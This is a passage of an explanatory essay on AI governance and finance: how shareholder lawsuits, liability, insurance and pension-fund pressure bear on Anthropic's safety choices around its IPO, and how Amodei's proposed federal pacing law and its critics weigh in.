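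Shareholders have also won money over specific claims about safety. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that it put safety ahead of production, and had published injury rates that its shareholders said were falsely low. The shareholders sued, and after a judge refused to dismiss the case, the company that had since bought Massey agreed to pay $265 million.

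However, the risk of shareholder lawsuits gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Shareholders can test in court whether a developer kept a pledge to stop training at a stated level of danger, but they cannot do the same for goals described as "ambitious". Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with goals of that kind nine months before it listed. Securities lawyers would have had little reason to object to the change, but there is no evidence that they asked for it.

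### Who pays for a catastrophe?

The $265 million went to people who had owned Massey's shares, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims. Securities suits compensate investors for paying too much for their shares, so the damages depend on how far the share price fell, not on how many people were hurt. If a model caused a disaster that Anthropic had accurately described in advance, its shareholders might have no claim. The money for damages comes from the company or its insurers, so current shareholders largely pay former ones. A pension fund that bought at several different times could help pay for its own compensation.

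Victims must rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability. Such liability gives a developer a better reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Even if courts took everything the developer had, its shareholders' expected loss would be only $1.5 billion a year. If a precaution costing $3 billion a year removed the danger, it would on average leave society $7 billion a year better off but shareholders $1.5 billion a year worse off.

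Insurance normally narrows this gap, because insurers inspect customers before covering them and charge careless ones more. Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic accident might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The worst risks therefore lack an outside party with money at stake. American nuclear power companies have a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they buy as much cover as private insurers will sell, and if an accident exceeds that cover, all of them must contribute up to a limit. This gives each company a reason to care about the safety of the others' reactors. AI developers could share liability in the same way, though nobody can yet estimate their accident rates as well as engineers can estimate a reactor's.

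### The New York City Comptroller's letter

In mid-October 2026, Mark Levine, New York City's elected Comptroller, asked Amodei to pause the IPO until Anthropic resolved concerns over its governance, its safety and the pace of its development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. In his letter, Levine cited Amodei's own September argument that AI companies should be cautious about how fast they innovate, and reasoned that they should be equally cautious about when they go public (东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026)).

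New York City Comptroller Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion that provide for more than 750,000 people. He warned that a catastrophic safety failure after the listing could hit Anthropic's share price hard, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). But the city's private investments had less than $10 million of exposure to Anthropic, about 0.003% of the total, according to a CNBC report relayed in 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. This small stake gave Levine little influence as an investor, though his funds would be likely to own much more once index funds had to buy the shares.

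Anthropic opened talks with Levine's office, according to a Bloomberg report carried in La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York tras carta* (2026). On 15 October it also announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have employee-level access, but Amodei had promised that in September, so Levine deserves little credit for it. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution. In early November, after the prospectus revealed the founders' voting majority, Levine repeated the warning and objected to the weakening of shareholders' rights, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. Anthropic listed about two weeks later.

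Levine had tried something similar with SpaceX. In May, he and the heads of two other public pension systems, with more than $1 trillion between them, objected to its reported governance plans. They called the structure the most favourable to management ever brought to American public markets at that scale (New York City Comptroller, *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost*, 2026). SpaceX went public the next month, still under Musk's control. Even very large funds can do little by objecting when other investors are eager to buy the shares.

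### Why an investor who owns everything might prefer caution

A large pension fund holds shares in thousands of companies, so it bears some of the damage that each does to the others. New York City Comptroller Mark Levine also worries about AI's wider effects. In May his office published a report on how AI affects jobs, wages and taxes, and the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Mark Levine Issues First-of-Its-Kind Report on AI’s Potential Impact* (2026) urges the city to raise its emergency reserve to 16% of tax revenue. Levine and a team of economists think AI is about equally likely to help or hurt the city's economy, according to City & State's *Levine* (2026). The article also quotes him on how much Wall Street has earned by financing the AI boom.

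Such an investor's interests can differ from those of Anthropic's other shareholders. In an invented example, a fund owns 1% of every listed company. Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and the others are worth $60 trillion combined. A safety delay would cost Anthropic $19 billion, the earlier estimate for receiving all its profits six weeks late. The delay would also reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. That accident would halve Anthropic's value and reduce the other companies' value by 5%.

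| Effect of the delay | Total | The fund's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Later profits at Anthropic | −$19.0bn | −$190m |
| Lower accident risk to Anthropic | +$7.5bn | +$75m |
| Lower accident risk to other companies | +$30.0bn | +$300m |
| Net | +$18.5bn | +$185m |

The fund would support the delay, but someone who owned only Anthropic shares would oppose it, because the first two rows add up to a loss of $11.5 billion.

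But the result is sensitive to small losses at the other companies, which include Nvidia, which sells the chips, and thousands of businesses that hope to profit from better models. If the delay cost them just 0.05% of their value, the fund would lose $115 million overall. A delay by one developer may also do very little to reduce the danger if others carry on, so a diversified investor should usually prefer a slowdown across the industry. The calculation also leaves out harm to people that doesn't affect share prices.

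Funds that want more caution at Anthropic cannot outvote its founders, and few could hold enough stock to enforce the trust agreement in court. They can vote against the three directors whom shareholders elect and submit proposals of their own. Those proposals will lose, but the funds can publicise how many outside shareholders voted with them. Investors have more influence when the company is raising money. A large lender could make outside safety audits a condition of a loan, much as Google made some of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue.

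Individual shareholders have little incentive to investigate a developer, as in Chen and Wittry's model of scattered shareholders. A fund that owns 1% of the market pays the full cost of an investigation but gets 1% of the benefit. Index funds also compete largely on low fees, which discourages them from spending money on investigations.

### Amodei's plan to bind every developer

Amodei's November essay proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under the proposal, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays Axios.

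The commercial argument for a common rule is that a developer loses far more money by waiting alone than by waiting with its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's own six-week delay as "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose two developers each have a finished model. The table shows what one of them earns in a quarter.

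| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $19bn | $14bn |
| Developer releases now | $24bn | $20bn |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release and earn $20 billion each. If both waited, each would earn only $1 billion less, but a developer that waited alone would earn $6 billion less. A law changes this choice only if it blocks early releases or fines them more than $6 billion. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

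A common rule would also weaken the pressure from the stock market. If analysts knew that every American developer had to wait 90 days, they would have no reason to lower their valuation of Anthropic in particular. Auditors could also tell investors whether a company's safety tests were adequate, which would reduce the ignorance that Stein's model depends on.

The plan's obvious weakness is that it would not bind foreign developers. If the best downloadable models are about four months behind, a 90-day wait could erase most of American companies' lead, and a second wait could erase the rest. The loss would be smaller if foreign developers rely on copying American models, because they would have to wait too. In September Amodei paired the slowdown with safety talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. Both would have to work for American companies to accept repeated delays.

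### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Critics who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei's September essay that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing its IPO and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that President Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but opposes leaving Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

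Fixed costs are the best reason to take the charge seriously. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. Congress could avoid this by exempting developers below a certain size. The waiting period would hold back the leaders and let smaller rivals catch up if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, but it would help preserve the leaders' advantage if it applied to every new model.

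Sacks would rather let product liability discipline developers than require government approval, Constantin (2026) reported in September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe will try a version of this from 9 December, when strict liability rules take effect. People harmed by a defective product, including software, will not need to prove that its maker was negligent. Liability should work reasonably well for ordinary accidents, and it doesn't require an official to judge a model in advance. But it fails for the same reason as insurance when a disaster is larger than the developer's assets, and Amodei's plan is meant to prevent such disasters.

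A rule can be good even if leading developers would gain from it, and its details are better evidence of their motives than their speeches are. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. A company looking for protection would more naturally ask for a single national standard that no state could exceed, so his position counts somewhat in his favour, provided that Anthropic's lobbyists ask Congress for what he proposes.
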